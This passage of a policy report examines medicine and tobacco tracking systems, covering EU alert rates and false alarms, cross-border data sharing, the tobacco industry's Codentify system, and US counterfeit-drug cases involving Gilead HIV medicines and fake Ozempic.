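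Scanner problems affect one user at a time. An incorrectly configured scanner can misread a valid code, and a pharmacist who types in the code by hand may mistype it. Either error leads to a search for a serial number that does not exist. Mac Namee reports that Irish pharmacies and their software suppliers had largely eliminated scanner and software faults by 2023.

Double decommissioning is harder to eliminate because it often results from normal work. In spring 2023, packs already decommissioned at another location were the largest source of avoidable alerts in Irish community pharmacies. Many of these packs had been lent. Hospitals are allowed to decommission packs on delivery, and generally do. If a hospital lends one of those packs to a pharmacy three weeks later, it is too late to reactivate the code, and the pharmacist's scan raises an alert.

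A second scan of a used code in a different place can mean that the code was copied, or that a borrower has scanned a pack the lender had already decommissioned. The Irish body advises the lender to enclose a note that the pack is already decommissioned, so that the borrower does not scan it again. The note prevents a false alarm, but it also replaces a database check with a piece of paper that could accompany a fake. The borrower can reduce this risk by confirming with the lender and doing a verification scan, which shows the pack's status.

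Staff also choose the wrong setting in their software. If a pharmacist checks a delivery in "dispense" mode instead of "verify" mode, the system marks the packs as used, and each one sets off an alert when a patient collects it. The opposite mistake is harder to notice and arguably worse. If the pharmacist dispenses a pack in "verify" mode, the scan succeeds but the code stays active, so a fake with the same code will later pass the check.

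### How many alerts there are for each fake

Whether an alert rate of 0.08% is low depends on the number of scans and on how few of them involve a fake.

Queirós does not state what the 0.08% alert rate is a share of. Fimvo explains its 0.01% as one alert for every 10,000 verification actions, and Mac Namee explains Ireland's 0.05% as one alert for every 2,000 packs scanned, so the rate is a share of scans. Queirós counts about 14 billion transactions a year, and 0.08% of that is 11.2 million alerts. Some of those transactions may not be scans at a pharmacy or wholesaler. A more cautious estimate takes the 10 billion packs a year that Mjaanes reports and assumes one final scan for 90% of them, which gives 7.2 million alerts. The system therefore produces roughly 7 to 11 million alerts a year.

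The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recorded 11 confirmed falsifications between 2019 and the Commission's report of July 2024, or about two a year. Dividing 11.2 million alerts by that annual figure gives about 5.6 million alerts for each confirmed case.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the share of scans that involve a fake or the genuine carton whose code it carries, s the chance that such a scan sets off an alert, and f the chance that any other scan does so. The probability that an alert points to a fake is then

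ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When fakes are very rare, this probability is almost exactly ps/f. With two detected cases in 14 billion scans, ps is about 1.4 in 10 billion. Dividing that by an f of 0.0008 gives about 1 in 5.6 million.

The comparison is rough. An alert is more informative than the calculation suggests, because the EMA's count covers only medicines with an EU-wide licence, not those licensed nationally, and because one confirmed case may involve hundreds of packs. But companies also have to notify the agency of falsified medicines that they discover in other ways, according to EMA's *Falsified medicines*, so some of the 11 may have had nothing to do with a scan, which would make an alert less informative. Even if the undercount is large and 200 fakes a year set off an alert, a hundred times as many, there would still be 56,000 alerts for each of them.

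The table shows what happens at lower alert rates, assuming 14 billion scans and the 145,000 connected users that Queirós reports.

| Alert rate | Alerts a year | Alerts a year for the average user | Alerts per fake, at 2 detected fakes a year | Alerts per fake, at 200 detected fakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (Europe, December 2025) | 11.2 million | 77 | 5.6 million | 56,000 |
| 0.05% (target limit) | 7 million | 48 | 3.5 million | 35,000 |
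| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 1.4 million | 10 | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.008% (tenfold reduction) | 1.1 million | 8 | 560,000 | 5,600 |

At the December 2025 rate, the average user gets an alert about every five days. With two detected fakes a year among 145,000 users, that user would wait some 70,000 years for an alert about an actual fake, and with 200 a year, more than 700 years. A pharmacist can therefore work a whole career in which every alert comes from a missed upload or a borrowed pack. After that experience, it is reasonable to ignore the next alert, although doing so defeats the purpose of the system. Some pharmacists even skip the scan, and they learned during the early stabilisation periods that they could hand over a pack despite an alert.

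Fimvo's *Processes for handling and investigating alerts* requires staff to treat every alert for a medicine covered by the rules as a suspected falsification until they have resolved it. In the early German procedure, the company that marketed the medicine had seven business days to explain an alert, after which the system automatically reported it to the authorities as a suspected falsification. If each of 11.2 million alerts took ten minutes to handle, the work would occupy about 1,100 people full-time for a year.

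A tenfold reduction in errors would make each alert ten times as informative, but almost all alerts would still be false. The larger benefit is that staff would have time to take them seriously. A pharmacy with eight alerts a year can telephone the manufacturer about each one. Finland is already close to this level. Fimvo counts around 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday, so the whole country has about 45 alerts a day. In Ireland, where the alert rate was five times as high, 60% of pharmacies had no alerts in April 2023 and another 20% had just one.

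Sorting the alerts may achieve more than reducing their number. A thousand alerts from one new batch on the morning after its release almost certainly mean a failed upload, whereas a single pack that pharmacies in two countries have tried to dispense deserves a closer look. Arvato Systems' *Alert Management* advertises a tool that aims to identify the cause of 95% of alerts and group them automatically. An automatic label can be wrong, and even if the tool achieves its aim, the remaining 5% would come to 560,000 alerts a year. Countries are still adding tools for managing alerts. In August 2026 Romania's medicines agency, NAMMDR, announced a national platform in its *Notification on the implementation of the National Alert Management System (NAMS)* (2026). Pharmacies, wholesalers and hospitals can use it to see their alerts in real time and add comments and documents.

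The checks can be worthwhile even with a low success rate, because a scan takes seconds and a fake cancer drug can kill. They may also deter counterfeiters who would otherwise try to sell to pharmacies, and the count of alerts doesn't include fakes that were never made. Comparing false alarms with real ones therefore measures the work the system creates but only part of its benefit.

### An audit trail that stops at the border

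When an alert looks serious, investigators want to know where the code has been. The EU regulation requires the system to give them a full audit trail, but according to the European Commission, national authorities cannot immediately trace a pack's history beyond their own country.

Part of the reason is the split between national repositories. The split works well for a pharmacist, who needs to know whether a pack is active now. But if the code of carton 7K2M9Q fails in Warsaw, an investigator needs to know who scanned it before, when, and whether the same code has turned up in Madrid. Those scans may be in the records of several national bodies, each of which answers to its own authorities.

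European investigators may therefore have to go from country to country, much as American inspectors go from firm to firm. The delay matters for the kind of crime the system should be best at exposing. If a criminal spreads copies of one batch over five countries, each national body sees only a few alerts and can easily mistake them for technical errors, because the pattern is obvious only when someone can see the alerts from all five.

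The other part of the reason is who runs the system. The trade groups on the governing boards represent manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists, among others, and the European Commission reports that this has led to internal conflicts over the use of the information in the system. It does not describe the disputes in detail, but pharmacies and wholesalers probably have a commercial reason to keep their scan data private. The scans would show a manufacturer how fast each pharmacy sells its drugs, and could show a wholesaler's customers where its goods come from.

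A government that ran the database itself could break such a deadlock. Here the authorities supervise organisations whose members have to agree before anything changes, and the software contracts slow even the changes they agree on. All 19 national authorities in the Commission's survey used the system for investigations, but only 11 used it to supervise firms. Queirós listed better reports for the national authorities among the projects under way after the December 2025 figures came out.

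### Fakes that nobody scanned

Operating statistics leave out fakes that never reach a scanner. Most of the falsified medicines that European authorities find are outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. A customer who orders slimming pills from such a site receives them by post, and no pharmacist checks them.

Some fakes may also pass through pharmacies undetected. A pharmacist may skip the scan, as happens with roughly one pack in ten. A fake with a copied code may reach the counter before the genuine carton. Or the second carton may set off an alert that somebody attributes to a borrowed pack. The European Commission accepts that some falsifications may have gone undetected, because users were slow to connect to the system and the stabilisation periods were long.

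The few historical figures are not enough to show whether the system has reduced the number of fakes. The EMA recorded 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016 and 11 confirmed cases between 2019 and 2024. These counts are not directly comparable because the first includes unconfirmed cases, and because neither the agency nor the national authorities monitored falsifications consistently before the new rules.

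In one American pilot, the software company LSPediA made mock bottles and mixed them into a test of returned drugs to check whether the verification router would reject them. A regulator could run a similar test at pharmacy counters by sending out harmless dummy packs with copied codes and counting how many the staff stop. This would give a direct estimate of s in the formula, which the statistics leave out, and would include the effect of skipped scans and ignored alerts. In the United States, the test could cover only purchases and returns, because the law doesn't require a scan at the counter.

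## Audits and industry documents: who holds tobacco data and who shares it

European drug investigators lose a pack's trail at the national border. The tobacco treaty has a global focal point to prevent this for cigarettes, through which the country that seizes a pack can question the country that coded it. Nearly two years after the focal point opened, there were still no figures on whether anyone used it. Customs officers can also ask the cigarette companies, which often know more about their products and customers than a government does. But the companies have also wanted to run the tracking systems. This raises the question of how far a government can rely on records that belong to the company whose products are diverted, and Nvidia's monitoring software raises the same question for chips.

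### A mailbox for codes

The focal point, an encrypted messaging system, opened on 26 September 2023. People do all the work by hand. Under the plan that a working group of the Parties drew up in 2023, the requesting officer has to look up the code in the library of patterns, and an official in the other country copies it into the national tracking system and types a reply.

Only the two countries exchanging messages can read them, but the software counts them. It should report how many Parties have registered, how many codes they have asked about, how long replies take and how many messages nobody has dealt with. These numbers would be a fairly good measure of whether the treaty's information sharing works.

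Nobody has published figures on use of the global information-sharing focal point. At first only the working group's members could try the system, in a voluntary pilot. In February 2024 the Meeting of the Parties, in *Global information-sharing focal point* (2024), invited every Party to name administrators, who would then give officers access, and asked the treaty's secretariat to report regularly on use. The Convention Secretariat's *Global information-sharing focal point (Article 8 of the Protocol)* (2025) reported that the Parties were still naming administrators by 30 July 2025, so there were no statistics or feedback. Before the Parties met in Geneva that November, GATC complained in *MOP4 at a glance* (2025) that the agenda called for little more than noting such reports. There was no sign of any later figures by 5 December 2026.

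Some members of the pilot may have exchanged useful messages that aren't in any statistics. But the system can't have handled many cases, because its users are still waiting for passwords.

The working group planned two upgrades. Version 2 would recognise a code's pattern automatically, so officers would no longer need the library. It would take six months to build and cost $140,000. Version 3 would also connect to the national tracking systems, and the official who replies would only have to approve the query and the answer. The group recommended waiting until the treaty has a minimum of 80 to 120 Parties and at least half of them (70% for version 3) send and receive requests.

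The treaty has not yet reached that point. In 2025, 69 Parties had to report on their progress, and the Dutch government's treaty database shows only Vanuatu, Yemen and Albania ratifying since then. The rule sensibly avoids paying for software that nobody needs, but it is partly circular, because officers are less likely to use a system that makes them compare code patterns by eye. The cost of version 2 is also small. At the end of 2023, Parties owed the treaty about $3.0 million in contributions, more than 20 times that cost, according to the Convention Secretariat's *Performance and progress reports* (2025).

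A better way to send queries between countries would not help if the country that receives a query lacks the data to answer it. In 2023, 57% of Parties reported that they had a tracking system. The Convention Secretariat's *Collection of information on tracking and tracing systems* notes that their reports don't contain enough detail to tell whether these systems meet the treaty's requirements. The secretariat then interviewed some of the Parties that had a system. Most could share information, but many did not collect everything that Article 8 requires them to make available, and some kept the data in several separate databases. Most had hired an outside supplier, normally through a public tender, and one government had built its own technology. The interviews covered only countries that had a system and agreed to talk about it, so the rest are probably further behind.

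### What governments report about sharing

Countries can also cooperate without the focal point, for example through police networks or by letter. The WHO FCTC Secretariat asked about this in its 2025 survey, which 46 of the 69 Parties answered.

| Cooperation with other countries | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a mechanism for working with foreign law enforcement | 72% | 19% | 9% |
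| Shared enforcement information | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Gave administrative assistance, for example between customs services | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Took part in investigations with other countries | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Gave mutual legal assistance | 22% | 52% | 26% |

Mutual legal assistance is formal help with another country's criminal case, such as obtaining evidence for its courts. Only 10 of the 46 governments had given or offered it. Many more governments have a mechanism for cooperation than have used it, though a country whose seizures had no foreign links would have had nothing to share.

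The share of Parties that had exchanged enforcement information probably changed little between 2023 and 2025. The Convention Secretariat's *International cooperation under the Protocol* (2025) gives the 2023 share as 27%, or 17 of the 62 Parties that had to report. The 41% for 2025 is a share of only the Parties that did report, and works out at 19 Parties. That is 28% of all 69 Parties, though the new questionnaire makes even this comparison with 2023 rough.

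Self-reports can overstate how much governments share. A government that answered a single query can tick "yes", just like one that sends information abroad every week, and the percentages don't distinguish between them. Governments with nothing to report also have the least reason to fill in the form. However, about six of the 23 Parties that sent no report are EU members, which have their own networks for sharing, so the true figure for all Parties is probably somewhat above 28%.

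The secretariat rarely receives even basic facts about seizures. In 2023 so few Parties supplied details that it could not identify any pattern in what smugglers carried or how they hid it. After the November 2025 meeting, Tobacco Asia's *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight* reported that the Parties had agreed to intensify information sharing. In its more modest decision on seizures, *Information sharing in relation to seizures by individual Parties* (2025), the Meeting of the Parties asked the secretariat to find out what data the World Customs Organization and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime already have, and to report back at the next session.

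### Forty seizures in four countries

For its 2026 audit, the European Court of Auditors picked ten tobacco seizures in each of Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania and checked for itself whether the authorities had shared information with another member state. They had done so in 14 of the 40 cases. The country totals were two, three, four and five, but the auditors don't say which total belongs to which country.

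With only ten cases from each of the four countries, chance alone could explain the differences between them. If the auditors drew the cases at random, two out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and five out of ten with 19% to 81%. The four countries also do not represent the whole EU. The auditors chose them partly for their seizures, illegal factories and smuggling routes, so officers there should have had a lot to share.

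Some of the 40 seizures may have been purely local, in which case there was nobody to tell. The auditors don't say how many had a foreign link, so the 35% figure is hard to judge. But they found that sharing was uneven even where there were signs that a case crossed borders. Customs officials in all four countries named faster and better-organised exchange with other states as a top priority, and complained that the information they received was sometimes late or incomplete. The auditors also surveyed the other 23 member states, and the 22 that replied again named stronger cross-border cooperation as one of the main things they wanted.

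In the Protocol survey, a customs service that shared information in two cases out of ten and one that shared it in five could both truthfully answer "yes".

Part of the problem is that officers have too many channels for exchanging information. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs one secure network, and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, runs another. Customs services can also exchange information on criminal matters under a separate convention, which has no communication system of its own. Most of the four customs authorities rely on Europol's network, and the auditors found officials using it for exchanges that legally belonged on OLAF's. The focal point will add another channel if it comes into general use.

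In Belgium and Romania, the health ministry is responsible for the treaty, although customs officers make the seizures and keep the statistics. OLAF set up a group for member states to discuss how to carry out the Protocol, but the group last met in January 2019. Authorities in all four countries told the auditors that they lacked guidance from the Commission.

Cooperation can work when a case is big enough. In 2023 Spanish authorities closed the largest illegal cigarette factory ever found in Spain. The factory belonged to a network that operated in six other countries. OLAF passed information between the investigators and helped them plan, and police arrested 20 people.

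Inside the EU, an officer can look up a tobacco code without another country's help, because every member state has access to the shared tracking database. The auditors instead tested whether officials pass on what they learn from a seizure. The database can show the last legal owner of a pallet, but the name of whoever rented the warehouse where it ended up is more likely to be in a police file in another country, where looking up a pack's code won't find it.

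### Codentify, the industry's own code

While governments were slow to share their data, the tobacco companies were offering them a finished system called Codentify. Gilmore and colleagues reconstructed its history from leaked company documents, patents and trademark registers.

Codentify printed two codes on each pack at the end of the production line. The first gave production details, such as the line and the time. The second had 12 letters and digits, which the system generated from the first using an encrypted digital signature. Anyone with the right software could check that the two belonged together. The check would expose invented codes, but it would expose copied ones only if the checker also kept a list of the codes people had already looked up.

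Philip Morris International (PMI) originally designed Codentify to tell real packs from fakes. Its two codes alone would not show who bought a pack, so a government would need separate sales records to trace one that was diverted. The companies later adapted the system to count packs for tax purposes. The count is useful to a tax office only if the factory can't produce packs outside it. The EU's independent code issuers are meant to reduce the risk of uncounted production.

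PMI filed its first patent for Codentify in October 2004, three months after settling the EU's smuggling case. In November 2010, while governments were negotiating the Protocol, it licensed the system for free to its three big competitors, British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International and Imperial Tobacco. Sharing one system gave the four companies a better chance of making it the standard than if each had promoted its own. According to the leaked documents, they feared that governments would otherwise choose secure tax stamps, such as SICPA's. They objected to the cost of the stamps and to their lack of control over them.

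The companies knew that governments would distrust a system that came from the industry. Under their 2010 agreement, each government would appoint an "independent reputable organization" to operate it. But the companies had already picked two candidates, Siemens and a small Danish firm called FractureCode. In 2011 they founded the Digital Coding and Tracking Association in Zurich. In its brochure, the association promised "Full Government control" but did not mention that the tobacco industry had developed and patented the product.

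The best-documented episode involves a 2012 tender in Kenya for tax stamps with tracking. BAT did not bid, but its staff bought the tender documents for FractureCode, found a consultant to represent FractureCode at a meeting with the tax authority, and apparently drafted a letter of protest for it to sign. They also wanted FractureCode to involve the Danish embassy. The embassy met the tax authority and billed FractureCode for nine hours' work. It is unclear whether the embassy or the tax authority knew of BAT's role. The contract went to SICPA at the end of the year.

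PMI also gave Interpol €15 million in 2012 to work with the Zurich association. Interpol made Codentify available to police forces through its register, and its secretary-general publicly promoted the system. A BAT manager wrote that Interpol's involvement would make the association and BAT more credible to governments. Interpol has since assured the Convention Secretariat by letter that it receives no tobacco money, directly or indirectly.

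### The companies' answer, and what the leaks can prove

In June 2016 the Zurich association announced that it had sold Codentify to Inexto, a company only a few weeks old. The reported price was one Swiss franc. A PMI spokesperson said that the system now complied with the tobacco treaty. Inexto's managing director, who had spent 14 years at PMI, later suggested that the company had rebuilt Codentify from scratch.

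Gilmore and colleagues were not convinced. Three of Inexto's senior people were co-inventors of Codentify and still shared patents with PMI companies in November 2017. A register of international trademarks listed 20 Codentify trademarks under PMI's name. PMI told the *Guardian* in June 2018 that it had transferred all of them and that Inexto was responsible for updating the registers. Slow paperwork could explain the older entries, but it is a less convincing explanation for applications dated as late as March 2017, nine months after the announced sale.

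The study concludes that governments should treat a tracking system as incompatible with the Protocol if it is based on Codentify or on any intellectual property that a tobacco company owns or once owned, or if firms with tobacco links promote it. Under this rule, Inexto's system would not qualify even if the company had rewritten all the software, as long as it built on PMI's patents. That seems harsh on an engineer who has left the industry, but the study argues that to prove independence case by case, a government would have to search patent registers and investigate suppliers' income, perhaps repeatedly, and a poor country's tax office has more pressing work. The EU still chose the case-by-case test, with its limits on tobacco shares and turnover. The study does not object to companies using Codentify privately against counterfeiters.

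The leaked papers are strong evidence of what the companies wanted, because they were written for internal use and give names and dates. They are much weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved, and in Kenya it failed. Many of the papers come from BAT, and some of the claims are allegations a former employee made in an employment tribunal dispute. Gilmore and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not see the contracts between the tobacco companies and the firms that promoted Codentify.

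The study offers little direct evidence that Codentify itself helped anyone smuggle. It cites press reports of charges in Argentina that PMI had used the system to hide how many cigarettes it produced, but charges don't establish that it did. It also notes that most illicit cigarettes were still the big companies' own brands after the industry had, by its own account, introduced Codentify in over 100 countries. The study suggests that either the technology was unfit or the companies' control made it useless. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show what would have happened without Codentify.

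The case against letting tobacco companies run a tracking system holds even without proof of sabotage. The companies are paid for diverted packs too, and if they controlled the system, they could decide how hard to look for those packs.

### Why customs officers still call the manufacturer

Governments have practical reasons to use manufacturers' systems and expertise. Manufacturers run the production lines and can start coding packs before a government has finished writing a tender, and Codentify avoided the cost of a physical stamp. Customs officials in the four audited countries told the European Court of Auditors that manufacturers provide training and technical support. The officials particularly valued the companies' experts during raids, for checking machinery and for judging whether seized cigarettes are genuine.

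The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, a campaigners' project, recommends that no government enter such partnerships, and argues that customs cooperation and domestic investment are enough. This is optimistic for now, since officers in four countries had informed a neighbour in only 14 of 40 cases. The companies are useful partly because governments share so little information with each other. Still, a government can take the industry's money without its technology. In several countries, manufacturers pay a fee for each code, which covers the cost of a system that an outside supplier runs.

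Expert help is also less reliable when the expert has an interest in the answer. Under the EU's agreements with BAT and Imperial, the companies make extra payments when authorities seize their genuine products. A company that helps decide whether seized packs are genuine would save money by calling them fake. The audit contains no evidence that this has happened, but someone other than the company should do the test. The EU has a central tobacco laboratory, but only 16 member states used it during the audit period. National authorities blamed its limited capacity and slow results.

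### Agreements that nobody has evaluated

The Commission and every member state except Sweden signed the agreements with BAT and Imperial in 2010. Besides the payments, they cover tracking measures, checks on the companies' customers, and intelligence on seizures and suspicious shipments. They expire in July and September 2030. A similar agreement with PMI ended in 2016.

The auditors found that nobody had ever revised the two agreements or assessed whether they work. OLAF, which manages them, has never issued a notice of non-compliance. That could mean that the companies have complied or that OLAF has not checked closely. Seizures now include fewer genuine products relative to counterfeits, but illegal factories in Europe also made more counterfeits over the same period, so the change is not clear evidence that the agreements work.

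The payments were too small to change much. Between 2006 and 2012, the four big companies' seizure payments equaled 0.08% of the excise duty governments were estimated to have lost, according to a calculation that Gilmore and colleagues cite. In 2018 the Commission asked the member states whether to end the remaining agreements early, and kept them because the states did not all agree. Even the manufacturers told the auditors that the arrangement was outdated and that they would rather pay national authorities directly.

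About half of the member states, including all four audited countries, have signed non-binding memorandums with tobacco manufacturers. Nobody knows how many memorandums exist, and the texts are generally secret. In the four countries, even the customs authorities did not know what their memorandums contained. The auditors therefore could not tell whether the memorandums respect the tobacco treaty's limits on dealing with the industry. They warn that enforcement could shift towards the problems that manufacturers care about. For example, a company that loses sales to counterfeits would like officers to raid illegal factories, but has less to gain from an inquiry into its own distributors.

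OLAF collects data on seizures from three sources, but only one separates genuine cigarettes from counterfeits. That source is a database for products covered by the agreements, so it presumably no longer includes PMI's brands. If the last two agreements lapse in 2030 and nothing replaces the database, the Commission could lose its only regular record of whether seized packs came from a legal factory, which investigators of diversion need to know first.

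The auditors want the Commission to decide by 2029 whether the agreements deserve renewal. Joossens and Roman (2026) recall in *A wake-up call for the EU* that in 1994 the same court criticised EU subsidies for growing tobacco, and that the EU began to phase them out a decade later.

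## Case records: falsified drugs that were caught and missed

Tobacco seizures are common enough for auditors to sample, but the EU's medicines agency recorded only 11 confirmed fakes among Europe's medicines in about five years. American court papers and FDA notices describe much bigger cases, in which fake and secondhand medicines reached pharmacies through the legal supply chain. A patient, a pharmacist or the manufacturer was usually the first to notice. Serial numbers helped investigators afterwards more than they helped stop the sales.

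### Eleven confirmed cases in the EU

According to the European Commission, the EMA had 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016 and has had 11 confirmed cases since 2019, all involving medicines with a single EU-wide licence. The drop from five a year to about two may partly or wholly reflect the difference between counting potential cases and counting confirmed ones. If investigators would have confirmed 40% of the potential cases, the rate was about two a year in both periods. Neither figure covers 2017 or 2018.

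There is no better baseline, because before the new rules the agency did not record fakes separately from thefts and other supply problems. National authorities deal with medicines that have national licences, and they differ on what counts as suspected or confirmed, so nobody can add up their cases. The Commission concludes that it cannot identify a trend, which fits the evidence better than the claim in its summary of "substantial and steady progress" in detecting fakes.

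Most known fakes were outside the legal supply chain. National authorities think the most likely targets are expensive medicines, such as cancer injections, and "lifestyle drugs", such as steroids and sexual enhancers, which people often buy online. The Commission does describe one medicine that left the legal chain and came back. Thieves took a colon-cancer drug from hospitals, somebody tampered with it, and wholesalers, some of them authorised, distributed it under false credentials. Under the current rules, many hospitals decommission packs on delivery, so the next person to scan a stolen pack would get an alert. A pack stolen before the hospital scanned it would pass unless somebody had reported the theft.

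The Commission does not say how many of the 11 cases began with an alert. According to the Commission, pharmacists and wholesalers rarely report a suspicious pack on their own initiative, partly because the regulation is unclear about who should do what. Queirós's newer figures, for December 2025, include the alert rate but not the number of fakes found through those alerts.

### HIV medicines with forged papers

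In August 2020 a pharmacy in California reported that a patient had returned a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine from the American company Gilead, with a different drug inside. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. More complaints about Safe Chain's bottles followed, according to Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021). Sunkara (2021), who supervised Gilead's investigation of the complaints, told the court that they were about sealed bottles with foreign tablets or objects inside.

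The bottles appeared genuine. Somebody had stripped off the foil, replaced the tablets and glued on a fake seal, leaving traces of the old foil in the grooves. The most common replacement was quetiapine, an antipsychotic, in tablets containing six times the recommended starting dose for many conditions. One patient later testified to losing consciousness for 24 hours.

Judge Donnelly's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) in Gilead's civil suit describes how the ring allegedly worked. Collectors paid cash for full and empty bottles from patients who were homeless or addicted to drugs. They cleaned off the pharmacy labels and created false sales records. Shell companies sold the bottles to licensed distributors, which sold them to pharmacies. The shell companies shut down when they attracted attention. Thousands of the bottles contained the right medicine.

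Gilead alleged that some of the forged transaction histories, which sellers still had to provide at the time, were easy to recognise as false. They began with a sale from Gilead to a firm that was not among the 16 authorised distributors listed on Gilead's website. Others showed the same drug arriving in several states on one day, or a firm selling a drug before receiving it. The better forgeries named an authorised distributor, and only Gilead or that distributor could tell that the distributor had never bought the lot.

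Gilead had to ask Safe Chain at least five times for the papers on the California bottle, and got them six months after the complaint. For another bottle, Gilead compared the history Safe Chain had given the pharmacy with the one it later sent to Gilead. The second version had an extra sale at the top, to an authorised distributor. The file's metadata showed that Safe Chain had created this version six weeks after selling the bottle.

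The rule that firms may trade only with authorised partners did not stop the sales either. One of Safe Chain's suppliers lacked the necessary licences. Gilead alleged that Safe Chain therefore bought the supplier's goods through a licensed wholesaler in Texas, which charged up to $1,500 an order to appear in the paperwork. Safe Chain's purchase orders listed the payment as a "PASS THROUGH FEE".

Gilead Sciences (2022) reported a total of 85,247 bottles sold with counterfeit documents over two years. Patrick and Charles Boyd, the brothers who owned Safe Chain, bought more than 28,000 black-market bottles for over $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*). Their director of compliance testified that they ignored her repeated concerns.

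A jury convicted both brothers in October 2025, and in March 2026 they were sentenced to 18 and 20 years in prison. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, an industry-backed group, lists the case as under appeal. A third defendant, Adam Brosius, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 97 months. Lazaro Hernandez, whom Gilead described as a kingpin of the ring, is serving 15 years, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2021). In the civil suit, Safe Chain agreed to pay Gilead $2.7 million. Safe Chain and the Boyds also accepted the *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York.

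The wire fraud charges carried much longer sentences than the charges of shipping unsafe medicine, as the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) explains. To win convictions for wire fraud, prosecutors had to prove that the Boyds had deliberately deceived their customers. The forged papers had not protected the pharmacies, but they presumably helped prosecutors by giving them a written record of the deception.

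### Secondhand bottles after the switch to electronic records

Gilead's most recent allegations concern sales made after electronic records of individual packages had become the rule for most firms. Gilead Sciences' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026) describes online marketplaces where licensed pharmacies sell medicines to each other. The buyer usually learns the seller's name only when the goods arrive.

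A pharmacist working with Gilead bought 12 bottles of the company's HIV medicines between December 2025 and February 2026, at 15% to 53% below the list price. Many had sticky patches or lifted ink, apparently because someone had peeled off a patient's label. Gilead used serial numbers and its distributors' records to trace ten of the bottles to pharmacies or medical institutions other than the ones selling them. Two of those pharmacies confirmed that they had dispensed their bottles to patients in October 2025. One bottle had gone from Gilead to the wholesaler McKesson, then to a pharmacy in Philadelphia, which dispensed it to a patient. A pharmacy in Queens sold it as new two months later.

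This is how tracing is supposed to work, and it would have been much harder with lot numbers. But the trace started only because Gilead was already suspicious and paid for the bottles. An ordinary buyer would have had less to go on. The pharmacist called three of the four sellers for the bottles' records and reached voicemail each time. Many of the independent pharmacies that buy on these marketplaces are probably also small enough for the FDA's exemption, so their suppliers may omit serial numbers from the records.

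Gilead caught another bottle without buying it when one of the four sellers returned some Biktarvy for credit. The printed expiry date was January 2026, but the date in Gilead's records was January 2024, and somebody had apparently changed the last digit. The seller also claimed to have bought the bottle from McKesson, which had never received any of that lot. The check worked because Gilead held the original data and stood to lose money if it accepted a false story.

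### Three batches of fake Ozempic

Ozempic is a diabetes injection made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk. American authorities have found counterfeit copies in the legal supply chain at least three times since 2023.

In December 2023 the FDA (2025) announced that it had seized thousands of units. The pen labels, cartons, leaflets and needles were counterfeit, so nobody could be sure that the needles were sterile. The FDA told pharmacies and patients to look for lot NAR0074 with the serial number 430834149057. If all the fakes carried that number, the counterfeiter had printed one identifier thousands of times.

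Novo Nordisk told the FDA about several hundred more counterfeit units on 3 April 2025, and the agency seized them six days later. Their lot number was real, but their serial numbers, which all began with 51746517, were fake (HealthDay, *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic*, 2025). Serialization clearly helped with the clean-up because pharmacies could pick out the fakes and keep the genuine pens from the same lot. A warning by lot number alone would have covered both.

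The third warning, in December 2025, followed another report from Novo Nordisk and the seizure of dozens of units. The counterfeits again carried a real lot number. The FDA published no serial number and told people to check whether the letters "EXP/LOT" were printed to the left of the date or above it. The counterfeiter may have copied genuine serial numbers, which would make them useless for telling the pens apart, or the FDA may have chosen a sign that patients could see for themselves.

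Novo Nordisk reported these pens on 18 November, 12 weeks after the deadline for wholesalers to exchange package-level records. Some may have entered the supply chain earlier, so they do not prove that the new records failed. The FDA did not explain in its notice how the company found either of the 2025 batches, but a failed serial number check is one possibility.

In September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced charges against two people who allegedly obtained fake Ozempic from China and sold it to American distributors at deep discounts between July 2023 and April 2024. They allegedly continued after the first seizure and public warning. Buyers can use a published serial number to spot existing fakes, but a counterfeiter can print a different number on the next batch.

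### The step at which a check would have worked

| Case | First noticed by | Identifier | Check that would have stopped the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV medicines, 2020–21 | Patients and pharmacies | Probably genuine, on a reused bottle | A scan for used codes when the wholesaler or pharmacy bought the bottle |
| HIV medicines sold online, 2025–26 (alleged) | Gilead, through test purchases | Genuine, on a reused bottle | The same scan, or refusing a bottle that came without records |
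| Ozempic, December 2023 | Not stated by the FDA | One serial number given for thousands of units | Comparing the serial numbers within a delivery |
| Ozempic, April 2025 | Novo Nordisk | Real lot, false serial numbers | A query to the manufacturer at the first honest firm's purchase |
| Ozempic, December 2025 | Novo Nordisk | Real lot, serial numbers unknown | A query if the numbers were invented; a scan for used or duplicate codes if someone copied them |

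The April 2025 pens are the best argument for routinely checking serial numbers. Their lot number was real, so records kept by lot could look normal. A query about a single pen would have exposed the batch, because Novo Nordisk had never issued its serial number. But US law did not, and still does not, require a wholesaler or pharmacy to send that query for an ordinary purchase.

The same query would have cleared the secondhand HIV bottles, since Gilead had issued their numbers. The DSCSA's newer records don't solve this problem, because a dishonest seller can scan the codes on a box of secondhand bottles and send the buyer a matching file. To discover the fraud, somebody would have to trace each bottle from Gilead to the pharmacy that last owned it legitimately and find that the pharmacy had never sold it on.

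A European scan would have been much better at catching these bottles, because the first pharmacy would already have marked them as used. EU rules would have required Safe Chain to scan them, but a wholesaler in on the fraud would have skipped this, leaving the check to the pharmacist at the counter. By then the pharmacy would have paid for the bottle, but the patient would not yet have taken the tablets.

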